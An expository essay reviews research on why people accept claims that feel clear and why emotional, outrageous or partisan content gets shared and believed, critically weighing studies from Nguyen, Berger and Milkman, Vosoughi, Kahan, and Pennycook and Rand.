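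Unkelbach's participants learned quickly because they found out after every answer whether they were right. Someone with mistaken ideas about building bridges also finds out when the bridges collapse. But many political and moral claims, and scientific ones that a layperson cannot check, never fail so obviously, so people can keep misreading ease in those areas without noticing.

### The feeling of understanding

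That last point comes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *The seductions of clarity*, which is about a richer feeling than ease. Nguyen uses "clarity" to mean the feeling of understanding something, whether or not one does understand it. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. People have too little time and attention to follow every question to the end, so they need a rough signal that they have thought about something enough.
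2. The feeling of clarity is one such signal. Confusion tells people to keep going, and clarity tells them they can turn to something else.
3. The feeling can be present without the understanding. To be sure of really understanding something, a person would have to carry out the long investigation that the signal is there to save.
4. Other people can therefore produce the feeling on purpose, by offering ideas that make things seem to fall into place and that are easy to use for sorting and explaining new events.
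5. Someone who accepts such ideas may stop inquiring before finding out what is wrong with them.

A manipulator has an advantage at the fourth step over people who want to get things right, because a manipulator can fit ideas to whatever feels most satisfying instead of to the facts. The imitation also doesn't have to survive close inspection if it keeps people from checking.

Nguyen's first case is the echo chamber, which he defines as a group whose members have learned to distrust outsiders. He draws on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who presented politics as a struggle between his own side and a hostile establishment. Anyone who accepts this picture can immediately explain almost any disagreement, because critics in the press or the universities must belong to the other side. If the host has predicted that the press will accuse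 him of lying, the accusation confirms his prediction. Nguyen adds that explaining the accusation away is also easy and satisfying, so evidence that should make listeners reconsider the picture makes it feel even clearer.

His second case is quantification. The United Nations' Human Development Index gives each country a single number for its people's quality of life. Someone has to leave out much of the detail to produce a number that officials can add up and compare, and has to make debatable choices that aren't visible in the finished figure. At a university where Nguyen worked, staff entered students' test scores into a database that automatically counted them as evidence that the class, the department and the whole university were meeting their goals. He could see how each number supported the next, which felt like understanding, although the numbers may have been a poor measure of how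 well anyone was learning.

Nobody at the university needed to intend any harm. Nguyen defines hostile epistemology, in the paper of that name, as the study of how features of people's surroundings exploit weaknesses in their thinking, by design or by accident. He compares the accidental cases to a food company that keeps whichever recipes sell, and so exploits people's taste for sugar and salt without planning to. In the same way, people's choices about what to share could favour ideas that seem clear.

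### Does clarity end inquiry?

Nguyen presents the second step as a hypothesis that needs more testing. He supports it by arguing that it would explain both of his cases, but both have other explanations. Limbaugh's listeners may have rejected criticism out of distrust or loyalty, and university staff fill in databases because their employers require it.

The third step, that people can feel they understand when they don't, has good experimental support. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how the devices worked. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker for simple facts and for procedures such as baking biscuits. The experiment shows that people had overrated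 their understanding and suggests that they had never tested it. It doesn't show that feeling sure had kept them from looking further.

Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013) reported that when they asked people to explain how political policies would work, people felt they understood the policies less and their opinions became more moderate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated the experiments and also found that people felt they understood less, but their opinions were no more moderate. So people do seem to overestimate how well they understand policies, but it is doubtful that this keeps their political opinions strong.

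Simple explanations get more credit than they deserve, at least in some tasks. Tania Lombrozo (2007) described aliens with two symptoms that could be explained by either one disease or a combination of two. People preferred the single disease and needed disproportionately strong evidence to favour the combination. But when Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues (2017) asked people to rate explanations from Reddit and elsewhere online, people preferred those that mentioned more causes. A conspiracy theory could appeal to both preferences because it links many events to one hidden cause, though neither study tested this.

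Few experiments have looked directly at when people stop seeking information. Candice Mills and colleagues (2019) let children aged seven to ten explore questions about animals on a tablet. The children asked for further information more often after circular explanations than after ones that described a mechanism, and more often after explanations they had rated as poor. Nguyen's account predicts this, but it is also sensible to stop after a good explanation.

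In a result that fits less well, Emily Liquin and Lombrozo (2022) found that adults who were more satisfied with an explanation were more curious about related questions. Their satisfaction depended mostly on how much they thought they had learned and was only weakly related to how much they had actually learned.

The two findings are compatible if a satisfying explanation leads people to stop asking the question it answers and start asking related ones. Believers in a flat Earth, whom Nguyen also discusses, still seem to think about the shape of the Earth. They may have stopped asking whether their theory is true while they continue using it to explain new things. If so, clarity redirects inquiry more than it ends it, and a person could do a great deal of research without getting close to finding the flaw in their theory.

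### Limited minds have to stop somewhere

It can still be reasonable to stop investigating when something seems clear. Nguyen admits that in one week he did not look into his children's new vitamins or the background of a doctor he saw. Someone who insisted on settling every such question would never get to most of them. He objects to explaining false beliefs mainly by gullibility or laziness, because careful people also have to use shortcuts that others can exploit.

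The philosopher J. D. Trout thinks scientists should largely ignore the feeling of understanding and judge explanations by whether they predict correctly. Nguyen thinks this may suit a community that can work on a problem for generations, but is little help to someone deciding how to vote. He advises treating an unusually strong feeling of clarity as a reason to look more closely, much as people have learned to be wary of food that tastes a little too good.

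That is also a shortcut, and it will sometimes lead people to doubt ideas that seem clear because they are right. Nguyen avoids spirits with attractive labels because he assumes the maker has spent the money on marketing. For years this kept him from an excellent local rye, which had an attractive label because the distiller had an artist in the family.

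## Why emotional content is noticed and passed on

Ease of processing mostly affects whether people believe a claim. Emotion seems to matter more for whether they open a story and whether they pass it on. The same feeling can affect those two decisions differently, and a study of either one cannot show whether emotion also makes people more likely to believe the story.

The particular emotion a story evokes also matters. Emotions differ in valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant they feel, and in arousal, which is how much they stir a person up. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger is high in arousal and sadness is low. Awe and amusement are pleasant and arousing, while contentment is pleasant and calm.

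### Arousal and the most e-mailed articles

Sharing is an action, and arousal prepares people to act. Berger and Milkman (2011), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, therefore expected people to share arousing content more often, whether pleasant or not, and saddening content less often. They recorded all 6,956 articles that appeared on the New York Times home page between 30 August and 30 November 2008, and checked every 15 minutes which ones were on the site's list of most e-mailed articles. One in five made the list. A computer program counted the positive and negative words in every article, and human raters judged how much awe, anger, anxiety and sadness a random sample of 2,566 articles evoked.

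An article one standard deviation above average in anger was 34% more likely to make the list, which would raise a 20% chance to about 27%. The increase was 30% for awe and 21% for anxiety, while sadness reduced the chance by 16%. More positive articles were also 13% more likely to make the list, contrary to the common belief that people prefer to pass on bad news.

These estimates allow for how useful, interesting, surprising and long the articles were, how famous their authors were and how long they stayed in prominent positions. The effect of anger was about as large as the effect of 2.9 extra hours as the lead story. But articles that make people angry may differ from others in ways nobody measured. The autumn of 2008 included a financial crash and a presidential election, and two of the articles that scored highest for anger were about Wall Street bonuses and payments to an adviser of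 John McCain.

Berger and Milkman also ran three small experiments, each comparing two versions of a story. In the first, 49 people read that a sausage company had hired either a farmer or, more amusingly, a rabbi to promote its pork. Their average willingness to share the story, on a seven-point scale, was 2.92 for the farmer and 3.97 for the rabbi. In the second, 45 people read about an airline that had damaged a band's guitars. Willingness averaged 5.71 when the baggage handlers seemed not to care and the airline refused to pay, compared with 3.37 for the other version. In the third, 47 people read about a woman relearning how to use her injured hands. Willingness averaged 3.80 when she had fallen down the stairs at work and 2.39 when she had been hurt in the attacks of 11 September 2001.

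The differences correspond to a d of roughly 1.0 to 1.3, about three times the effect of repetition on truth ratings. Experiments this small reliably detect only large effects, so published results tend to overstate the effect size. The experiments also used only one pair of stories for each emotion, and people may have chosen not to share the story about the attacks out of tact. Participants' ratings of how "fired up" they felt statistically accounted for the differences in sharing, but the stories could have changed both the ratings and the sharing for some other reason.

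Berger (2011) tested arousal more directly by having students either jog on the spot or sit still before reading a neutral article. The joggers were more than twice as likely to e-mail it to someone. That experiment was also small, but it raised arousal without changing the content, so it is better evidence that arousal itself prompts sharing.

### What people open and what they pass on

People usually open an article before they e-mail it, so the New York Times list reflects both the decision to open and the decision to send. There is unusually good evidence about the first decision from Upworthy, a website known for clickbait, which tested headlines by showing visitors different versions for the same story. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these trials from 2013 to 2015. Visitors saw the 53,699 headlines about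 205 million times and clicked about 2.8 million times.

In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one negative word added about three clicks for every 10,000 people who saw the headline. Click rates often differed by much more than that between headlines for other reasons. For a story about a little girl and some cartoons, "I Knew Which One She's Pick, But It Still Crushed Me" had a click rate of 1.10%, while a headline that called her comments troubling had 0.66%.

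Upworthy randomly assigned headlines to visitors, but its editors wrote them, so headlines with more negative words may also have been more specific or more suspenseful. The trials show that one headline can attract more clicks than another for the same story, but they are weaker evidence that negative words are the reason.

The results for particular emotions differ from those in the New York Times study. The table gives the relative change for a one-standard-deviation increase in each quality.

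| Quality | Odds of a click on Upworthy (Robertson and colleagues) | Chance of making the most e-mailed list (Berger and Milkman) |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | No clear effect | +34% |
| Fear or anxiety | −0.7% | +21% |
| Sadness | +0.7% | −16% |
| Positive wording | −0.8% | +13% |

Robertson and colleagues suggest that people click in private but share in public, where they also consider what others will think of them. That would explain why someone might read a sad story and not share it. But the two studies are hard to compare because, for the three emotions, Robertson and colleagues counted words in headlines, whereas Berger and Milkman had people judge whole articles. The two sites also probably had different readers. The table alone therefore doesn't show that sadness attracts readers and discourages sharing, but it does make clicks an unsafe measure of what people will share.

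### Disgust and urban legends

Stories also spread by word of mouth, and people can change them as they retell them. Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001) proposed in *Emotional Selection in Memes* that stories survive partly because they evoke a feeling most people share, whether or not the stories are true. They called this emotional selection and tested it with disgust, because it is less obvious why people would pass on something revolting.

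In their first study, 63 students rated 112 urban legends, most of which contained something disgusting. One of the most popular was about people who lick toads to get high. Students were more willing to pass on the more disgusting legends, but this association appeared only after the researchers controlled for how plausible and informative the legends were. Students were also more willing to pass on more plausible legends.

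The second study varied how disgusting the stories were. In one legend, a man buys a drink with a dead rat at the bottom. In the mild version he notices the smell and drinks nothing, in the middle version he drinks the liquid, and in the strong version he also swallows pieces of rat. Each of 42 students read 12 legends, all at the same level of disgust, and rated their willingness to pass them on using a seven-point scale. The strong versions scored 0.71 points higher than the mild ones, while the middle versions scored almost the same as the mild ones. The strong version scored higher than the mild one for 10 of the 12 legends.

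Students' answers about what they would retell may not match what people actually retell, so the third study counted how many of ten urban-legend websites included each of 76 legends. The researchers listed seven kinds of disgusting content, such as contact with rats or eating something contaminated. Each additional kind in a legend raised its chance of appearing on another site by about 20%. The websites existed to collect and debunk well-known legends, so appearing on them is some evidence that a legend was popular, although the people running them may also have enjoyed disgusting stories.

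Emotional selection can shape how a story changes as well as which stories people pass on. During the 1943 race riots in Detroit, a rumour among white residents began as a claim that a white woman had been raped on a bridge. In later versions, her attacker also killed her and then threw her baby into the river. Black residents had a rumour that white sailors had thrown a black baby from the bridge. Heath and colleagues point out that each change gave listeners more reason to be angry.

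Emotion may also help stories survive by making them easier to remember. In an experiment described by Stubbersfield, 120 people recalled urban legends in chains of three, each person reading what the previous one had remembered. Highly emotional legends were recalled more accurately than less emotional ones, and it made no difference whether they were pleasant or unpleasant.

It is harder to predict how widely reassuring stories will spread. Pleasant New York Times articles were shared more, but reassuring stories may also be calming, which may reduce sharing. Berger and Milkman infer that advertisements that relax people will spread less than ones that amuse them, though they did not test any. Heath and colleagues mention hopeful rumours that did spread widely, including wartime rumours that peace was close and a 1997 chain letter that promised people $1,000 from Bill Gates for forwarding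 it. But such news may excite people more than it soothes them, so these cases are weak evidence about whether calming stories spread.

Vindicating content makes people feel that they were right all along. It is probably both pleasant and arousing, like a win for their own team, so people are likely to pass it on readily. None of these studies separated it from other good news, and its appeal may come more from group loyalty than from arousal.

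### The dispute over moral words

In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analyzed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "fight" or "war", was associated with 20% more retweets. The researchers called this moral contagion and found that it was stronger within liberal and conservative networks than between them.

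A retweet count includes retweets by people who saw the message only because someone else had retweeted it, so it can exaggerate differences in appeal. If each share directly leads to an average of 0.5 more (a reproduction rate, R, of 0.5), the original tweet leads to an average of one retweet in total. If each viewer becomes 9% more likely to pass the tweet on, R rises to about 0.545 and the average total rises by 20%.

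Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, questioned whether moral-emotional words affect how far messages spread. For comparison, they tested a deliberately absurd explanation, "XYZ contagion", by counting the letters X, Y and Z in each message. In four of six sets of messages, including tweets about Covid-19 and the 2016 US election, messages with more of these letters spread further. Overall, a model based on moral-emotional words performed no better than the one based on letters.

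People presumably don't retweet a message because it contains a Z. The letters may be a proxy for something else, such as length, since longer messages have more room for both any given letter and moral-emotional words. With hundreds of thousands of messages, even a weak association can be statistically significant.

In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (2025), Brady, Rathje and colleagues repeated the original study on 849,266 messages, with an analysis plan registered in advance, and combined it with earlier studies in a meta-analysis. When Brady and Van Bavel first announced the meta-analysis, Hendrix reported in *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter* (2021) that it linked moral-emotional words with wider sharing.

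Preregistering the analysis prevents researchers from trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked. It does not answer the other half of Burton and colleagues' objection, because an association that is not causal can also replicate. It is reasonable to accept that messages with more moral-emotional words tend to spread further on average, but to doubt that adding such a word to a message would make it spread 20% further.

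It is also unclear at which stage moral language affects the spread of content. *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion*, by Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel, attributes this spread partly to attention, along with people's motives and the design of platforms. But on Upworthy, the odds of a click fell by about 2.4% for each standard deviation increase in a headline's moral words. Moral language might hold the attention of people already following a political argument without attracting readers in general.

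### Outrage and unreliable news

In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) asked whether unreliable news provokes more outrage than reliable news and whether outrage helps it spread. They analysed 1,063,298 links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets from 2017 and from August 2020 to February 2021, then ran two experiments with 1,475 people.

For the Facebook and Twitter data, the researchers classified links by professional organisations' ratings of the websites rather than checking each article. Some of the data covered articles or websites promoted by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that tried to spread discord in American politics. The agency presumably meant to provoke people with both reliable and unreliable links, which makes the comparison between them a demanding one. In another part, the researchers compared sources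 that the same users had shared, because reliable and unreliable news often reach different audiences.

The researchers measured outrage on Facebook by counting "angry" reactions, and on Twitter with a program that detects moral outrage in replies.

| Data | Outrage at unreliable sources compared with reliable ones | Outrage and sharing, reliable sources | Outrage and sharing, unreliable sources |
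|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Russian-promoted articles | 1.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Facebook, Russian-promoted websites | 2.33 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Facebook, sources shared by the same users | 1.23 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Twitter, Russian-promoted articles | 2.66 | 2.42 | 3.31 |
| Twitter, Russian-promoted websites | 1.87 | 5.39 | 9.05 |
| Twitter, sources shared by the same users | 1.57 | 10.15 | 6.89 |

The Facebook figures are regression coefficients, where 0 means no association, and the Twitter figures are ratios, where 1 means no association, so the two sets are not comparable. Unreliable sources provoked more outrage in every comparison, and also in two other data sets that graded websites on a continuous scale of quality.

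Outrage was associated with more sharing of both reliable and unreliable sources. On Facebook, the association was slightly stronger for unreliable sources in every data set. On Twitter, it was stronger for unreliable sources in two data sets and weaker in the third. The evidence that outrage is associated with sharing is therefore much more consistent than the evidence that it gives misinformation a special advantage.

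The direction of cause is also uncertain. When more people share a tweet, more people see it and reply, which raises the chance that at least one reply will express outrage. Popularity could therefore produce some of the large Twitter ratios. The Facebook association remained when the researchers allowed for audience size. But some people may have clicked "angry" because they thought an article was false, so the reaction doesn't always mean that the article made them outraged at its target.

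The experiments address some of these problems. Participants saw 20 headlines that Snopes had judged true or false, half of which had provoked strong outrage in earlier testing. One group of 730 rated how likely they were to share each headline. They were more willing to share the outrageous ones, by 0.25 on the statistical model's scale (95% interval 0.09 to 0.40). A headline's truth made no clear difference to their willingness to share it, and outrage increased that willingness about equally for true and false headlines.

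In this experiment, popularity could not have caused the outrage. But the outrageous and milder headlines were about different events, so they may also have differed in importance or interest. A stronger test would compare more and less outrageous versions of the same story, as Heath and colleagues did with disgust.

McLoughlin and colleagues also examined how often Facebook users shared links without opening them. The number of unread shares rose with the number of angry reactions, with coefficients of 0.31 to 0.63 for unreliable sources and 0.30 to 0.50 for reliable ones. They interpret this as a sign that outrage strengthens motives for sharing that are unrelated to accuracy, such as showing loyalty or taking a moral stand.

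The pattern could mean that anger makes people careless, but it would also appear if anger only made them share more. Links that provoked anger had more shares overall, so they would have had more unread shares even if the same proportion of people had clicked first. The researchers also found similar results for the other emotional reactions, so the pattern is not specific to outrage.

### False news and surprise

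In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral studied about 126,000 cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, each made up of an original post and all the retweets that followed from it. Fact-checking organisations had judged the stories in these cascades true or false. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, which took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The largest 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. Removing accounts that appeared to be automated did not change the conclusion.

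The researchers thought novelty might explain the difference. They compared the stories with tweets that a sample of users could have seen in the previous 60 days, and found that false stories resembled those tweets less than true ones did. Replies to false stories also expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness and trust. This broadly fits Heath and colleagues' finding that surprise and disgust both made students more willing to pass on urban legends. But the researchers did not vary novelty or emotion, and they acknowledged that they couldn't claim novelty caused the retweets.

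The sample also limits how far the result applies to news in general. Fact-checkers usually investigate claims that someone has reason to doubt, so the study's true stories were not typical of accurate reporting. On Facebook during the 2020 election, by contrast, misinformation spread more slowly than other content.

Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false stories travelled through longer chains of people. However, larger cascades of shares tend to have longer chains, whatever they are about. When Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander compared true and false cascades of the same size in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), the differences in shape almost disappeared.

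This suggests that false stories spread in much the same way as true ones but with a higher R, because each viewer was somewhat more likely to pass them on. It does not challenge the finding that false stories reached more people. Explaining that finding requires knowing what made people share the stories, and the shape of the cascades reveals little about that.

### Does emotion make claims more believable?

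Students were most willing to pass on the most disgusting versions of the urban legends, even though they judged those versions the least plausible. Plausibility still made students in the study more willing to share a story, so the disgust must have more than made up for these versions' lower plausibility.

In their second experiment, McLoughlin and colleagues asked 745 people to judge the accuracy of headlines rather than say whether they would share them. Outrage had no statistically significant effect on accuracy ratings for either true or false headlines. It also didn't clearly change discernment. The estimate was a small improvement of 0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.38 to 0.68. Participants' discernment was only 0.65 on the same scale, so outrage could have halved or doubled it without the experiment detecting the change.

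Other research is mixed. McLoughlin and colleagues cite a 2024 preprint by Samantha Phillips and others, *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, as evidence that emotional reactions to headlines improve discernment. One possible reason is that readers treat strong emotional language as a warning sign. But Cameron Martel, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2020) found that people believed false headlines more when told to rely on their emotions than when told to rely on reason. Belief in true headlines changed little.

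These findings may be compatible, because Martel and colleagues changed how people approached the headlines, while the outrage experiment changed which headlines they saw. People who decide by feeling may be easier to fool even if emotional stories are no more convincing on average. The effect of emotion on belief may also depend on whether the emotion fits what the person already thinks, which an average across all participants would hide.

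Emotion could still raise belief indirectly. If it makes people share a claim more, others will see the claim more often, and repetition tends to make claims seem truer. The effect of repetition is small for news headlines, but a story that people share because it disgusts or angers them could gain some believers this way, including readers who first found it implausible.

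## Why people believe claims that favour their group

People rate a claim as truer when it suits their politics. In the headline experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, participants were 10.1 percentage points more likely to call a headline accurate if it favoured their own party, although the headline's truth had a much larger effect. Jerit and Barabas (2012), who combined an experiment with surveys spanning two decades, found that partisans also knew more of the facts that confirmed their view of the world than of the facts that challenged it.

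People may believe claims that favour their group because they want them to be true. But opposing groups also start from different beliefs and trust different sources, and many people answer without thinking much when asked whether a claim is true. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| What researchers do | Motivated reasoning | Ordinary inference from different beliefs and trust | Lack of thought |
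|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for correct answers | The lean shrinks | The lean stays | Errors fall on both sides |
| Compare good reasoners with poor ones | The lean stays or grows | Depends on what each already believes | Good reasoners make fewer errors on both sides |
| Show news that gives no clue to its source's honesty | People still trust congenial news more | No lean | No clear prediction |
| Teach everyone the same facts | Each side dismisses unwelcome facts | Views move closer | Little change unless people stop to use the facts |

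### Wanting a conclusion

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants rather than the one the evidence best supports. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, proposed that motives affect which memories and rules of thumb people use. Someone who wants to be accurate uses those that seem most appropriate, while someone who wants a particular conclusion uses those most likely to produce it. People still can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that seems reasonable.

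In an experiment Kunda published in 1987, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little. Coffee drinking made no such difference among men, whom the article did not threaten, so the women's doubts probably didn't come from knowing more about coffee.

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave students arguments about gun control and affirmative action and asked them to be even-handed. The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They spent longer on opposing arguments, largely thinking of objections. When they could choose what to read, they favoured sources on their own side. Those with strong opinions or a lot of political knowledge tended to end up with more extreme views.

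In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argued that people often want the conclusion that keeps them in good standing with those they depend on. They called this identity-protective cognition. The group need not be a political party. Kahan wrote on the website of his Cultural Cognition Project that few people define themselves by ideology, and that political outlook is only a decent indicator of the ties that matter to them.

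### The gun-control table

To test this, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a difficult problem about numbers. Some of them read about a fictional study of cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* works through a version with these figures:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
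|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime increased in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban (75%) and in 107 of the 128 cities without one (84%), so the cities with a ban did better. Most people instead compare the 223 with the 107, or with the 75 cities with a ban where crime did not increase, and conclude that the ban made crime worse. If the researchers swap the column headings, the same numbers support the opposite conclusion. Other participants saw the numbers as results for a skin cream, which has no political meaning.

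Across all versions, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. Kahan and colleagues also measured numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using them carefully. Among roughly the most numerate tenth of participants, 75% solved the skin cream problem but only 57% solved the gun problem.

On the gun problem, highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. Among less numerate people the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues think this happens because the misleading answer occurs to everyone first. Numerate people who dislike it look again and find the mistake, while those who like it stop there.

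This result became famous because it suggests that teaching people to reason better could make them more partisan. But the evidence was never very precise, since the difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16.

Most attempts to repeat the finding have failed. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, listed one independent success, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. The count depends partly on judgement, since they classed *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) as mixed, while other researchers have described it as a failure.

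Kahan and Ellen Peters had objected that earlier replications used small samples of people who were easy to recruit. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They used the original study's numbers with five topics, including gun control, health care and taxes.

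More numerate people did better whether or not the answer suited them, and numeracy made almost no difference to the size of the partisan gap. On gun control, the gap was actually larger among less numerate people. Those below the median in numeracy were 19 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited them, compared with 2 points for those above it, although this difference could be due to chance.

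The partisan gap did replicate. People were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, and 8.1 points more likely after the researchers adjusted for participants' prior beliefs about the topic. Stagnaro and colleagues take this as support for some kind of motivated processing. That support is weaker than it looks, because a short survey measures prior beliefs imperfectly, and the influence of any beliefs it misses will be counted as an effect of politics.

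The gap doesn't always appear, either. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) gave 1,114 people similar tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on every topic.

Other research on reasoning ability is more mixed. A team led by Pennycook (2022) found only weak evidence that better reasoners were further apart on contentious scientific questions, and found that they generally held more pro-science beliefs. But the meta-analysis *Susceptibility to online misinformation* found that people who scored higher on analytical thinking had a stronger tendency to call headlines true when they suited their side. It is hard to say why headlines should differ from tables. A headline offers nothing to calculate, so a clever reader can only rely on what else they know, and people on opposite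 sides know different things.

### The same report, different trust

People can also reach opposite conclusions without wanting either of them. Suppose two readers think a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then an outlet reports that it is true. One reader thinks the outlet is right 90% of the time, whether a claim is true or false. By Bayes' theorem, that reader should now believe the claim with probability

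(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

The other reader thinks the outlet is right 55% of the time, and the same calculation gives 0.55.

Reading more widely doesn't necessarily bring readers into agreement. Suppose a second outlet independently reports that the claim is false. The reader who thought the first outlet 90% likely to be right thinks this one 55% likely to be right, and the other reader thinks the reverse. Although both started with the same view of the claim, read the same reports and reasoned correctly, the first reader now believes the claim with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.12.

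People can also trust a source more or less depending on whether it agrees with what they already believe. Suppose a reader thinks a new outlet is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or worthless (right half the time), and the outlet reports something the reader considers 90% likely to be true. The chance that the outlet is good rises from 50% to 62%. If the reader had considered the report only 10% likely to be true, that chance would have fallen to 26%. Judging the outlet this way is reasonable, much like doubting a thermometer that shows 40°C in a snowstorm.

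Taber and Lodge's students may therefore have rated opposing arguments as weaker because they had seemingly good reasons to think those arguments were wrong. Spending longer on a surprising argument is also sensible. The results are consistent with motivated reasoning but don't establish it.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, showed that much of the research in this field can't establish that people accept a claim because they want it to be true. In one common design, researchers describe the same study to everyone but switch its conclusion, as Kahan and colleagues did. In another, they attribute the same information to either party. Random assignment makes the groups alike, but the two versions can still differ in more than how much people want to believe them. People usually already considered the congenial conclusion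 more likely, and they usually trust their own party more. Either difference could explain why they judge one version more favourably.

In *The Fake News Effect*, Michael Thaler (2024) asked Americans factual questions about political topics, such as how crime had changed under Obama. Each person gave a figure that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the answer was higher, or lower, than their figure. They knew that the source of the message either always told the truth or always lied, and had to judge which.

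By each person's own estimate, a truthful source and a lying one were both 50% likely to say "higher", so the message gave no information about whether its source was truthful. People still thought the source more likely to be truthful when the message favoured their party. Different starting beliefs can't easily explain this, provided that people reported their midpoints accurately. This result is probably the best evidence that motive affects how people judge the truth of political claims.

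The effect of motive on learning may be modest. In *Learning Together Slowly*, Hill (2017) gave people messages about political facts. Each message had a known chance of being right, which removed differences in trust. On average, people changed their beliefs about 73% as much as Bayes' theorem required. They responded almost exactly as the theorem required to messages that agreed with what they already thought and too little to messages that didn't, but the two sides did not move further apart.

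Pennycook (2021), in *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, found that political divisions over the pandemic were largest in the United States. Americans who were sceptical about Covid-19 tended to distrust mainstream news outlets and trust conservative ones. They may have been sceptical because they got different information, but this finding doesn't rule out motive, because people outside the laboratory choose which outlets to trust, and may trust one partly for telling them what they want to hear.

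If different information is a large part of the problem, giving both sides the same facts should bring them closer. *Factual Knowledge can reduce Attitude Polarization* (Stagnaro, 2025) tested this with about a thousand people. Some received a large set of facts for and against gun control and a modest payment for learning them. They learned facts on both sides and their opinions became more moderate, and the effect was still visible a month later. Taber and Lodge's most knowledgeable students had become more extreme, so knowledge may have a different effect when people acquire it from both sides. The payment probably mattered too, since few people would otherwise study their opponents' best facts.

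### Not thinking it through

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019) offered a simpler explanation in *Lazy, not biased*. They asked 3,446 people to judge true and false political headlines and to take the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

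People who did well on the test believed false headlines less and were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the headlines suited their politics. Discernment was better for headlines that suited people's politics than for those that didn't. If people used their reasoning to defend their side, those who did well should have been especially good at persuading themselves of falsehoods that suited them.

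People who do well on the test may also know more about the news, so the correlation doesn't show that thinking helped. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bence Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) therefore changed how much people could think. Participants first judged headlines in a hurry while remembering a pattern, then judged them again with no time limit. The second time, they believed false headlines less, whether or not the headlines suited their party, and believed true ones about as much as before.

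This is good evidence that many people believe false headlines because they haven't thought about them. It doesn't explain why their first impressions favour their own side. Someone who answered carelessly and had no other reason to favour either side would accept flattering and unflattering falsehoods equally often. A complete explanation also needs a source for the bias, such as motive or prior belief, which people then fail to correct because they don't stop to think.

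### Paying for the right answer

Rewarding people for being right should reduce the influence of their wish to favour their group. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues offered Americans small payments for answering political questions correctly or admitting that they didn't know. The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) found in *You Cannot be Serious* that people gave answers about the economy that favoured their party even when they knew, or could have worked out, less flattering ones.

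*Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments in which 3,364 Americans judged news headlines. Paying participants for accuracy reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because they rated true news from the other party as more accurate (d = 0.47). Paying for accuracy seems to have done less to stop them believing falsehoods that suited them. Paying participants to identify headlines their political allies would like made them less accurate.

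Paying people for correct answers may change what they say without changing what they believe. Some may know the truth but give the partisan answer to show support, which researchers call expressive responding. Others may not know the answer and guess in their own side's favour, then guess more evenly when paid. Payment may also make people think harder, so Rathje and colleagues' result is as compatible with people not thinking carefully as with their being motivated to favour their side.

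Some people clearly give answers they don't believe. After the dispute over the size of the crowd at Donald Trump's first inauguration, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks (2018) showed people unlabelled photographs of his crowd and Barack Obama's much larger one, and asked which showed more people. Among Trump voters, 15% chose Trump's crowd, compared with 3% of Clinton voters. Better-educated Republicans were more likely to choose it, perhaps because they recognised the photographs and knew about the dispute.

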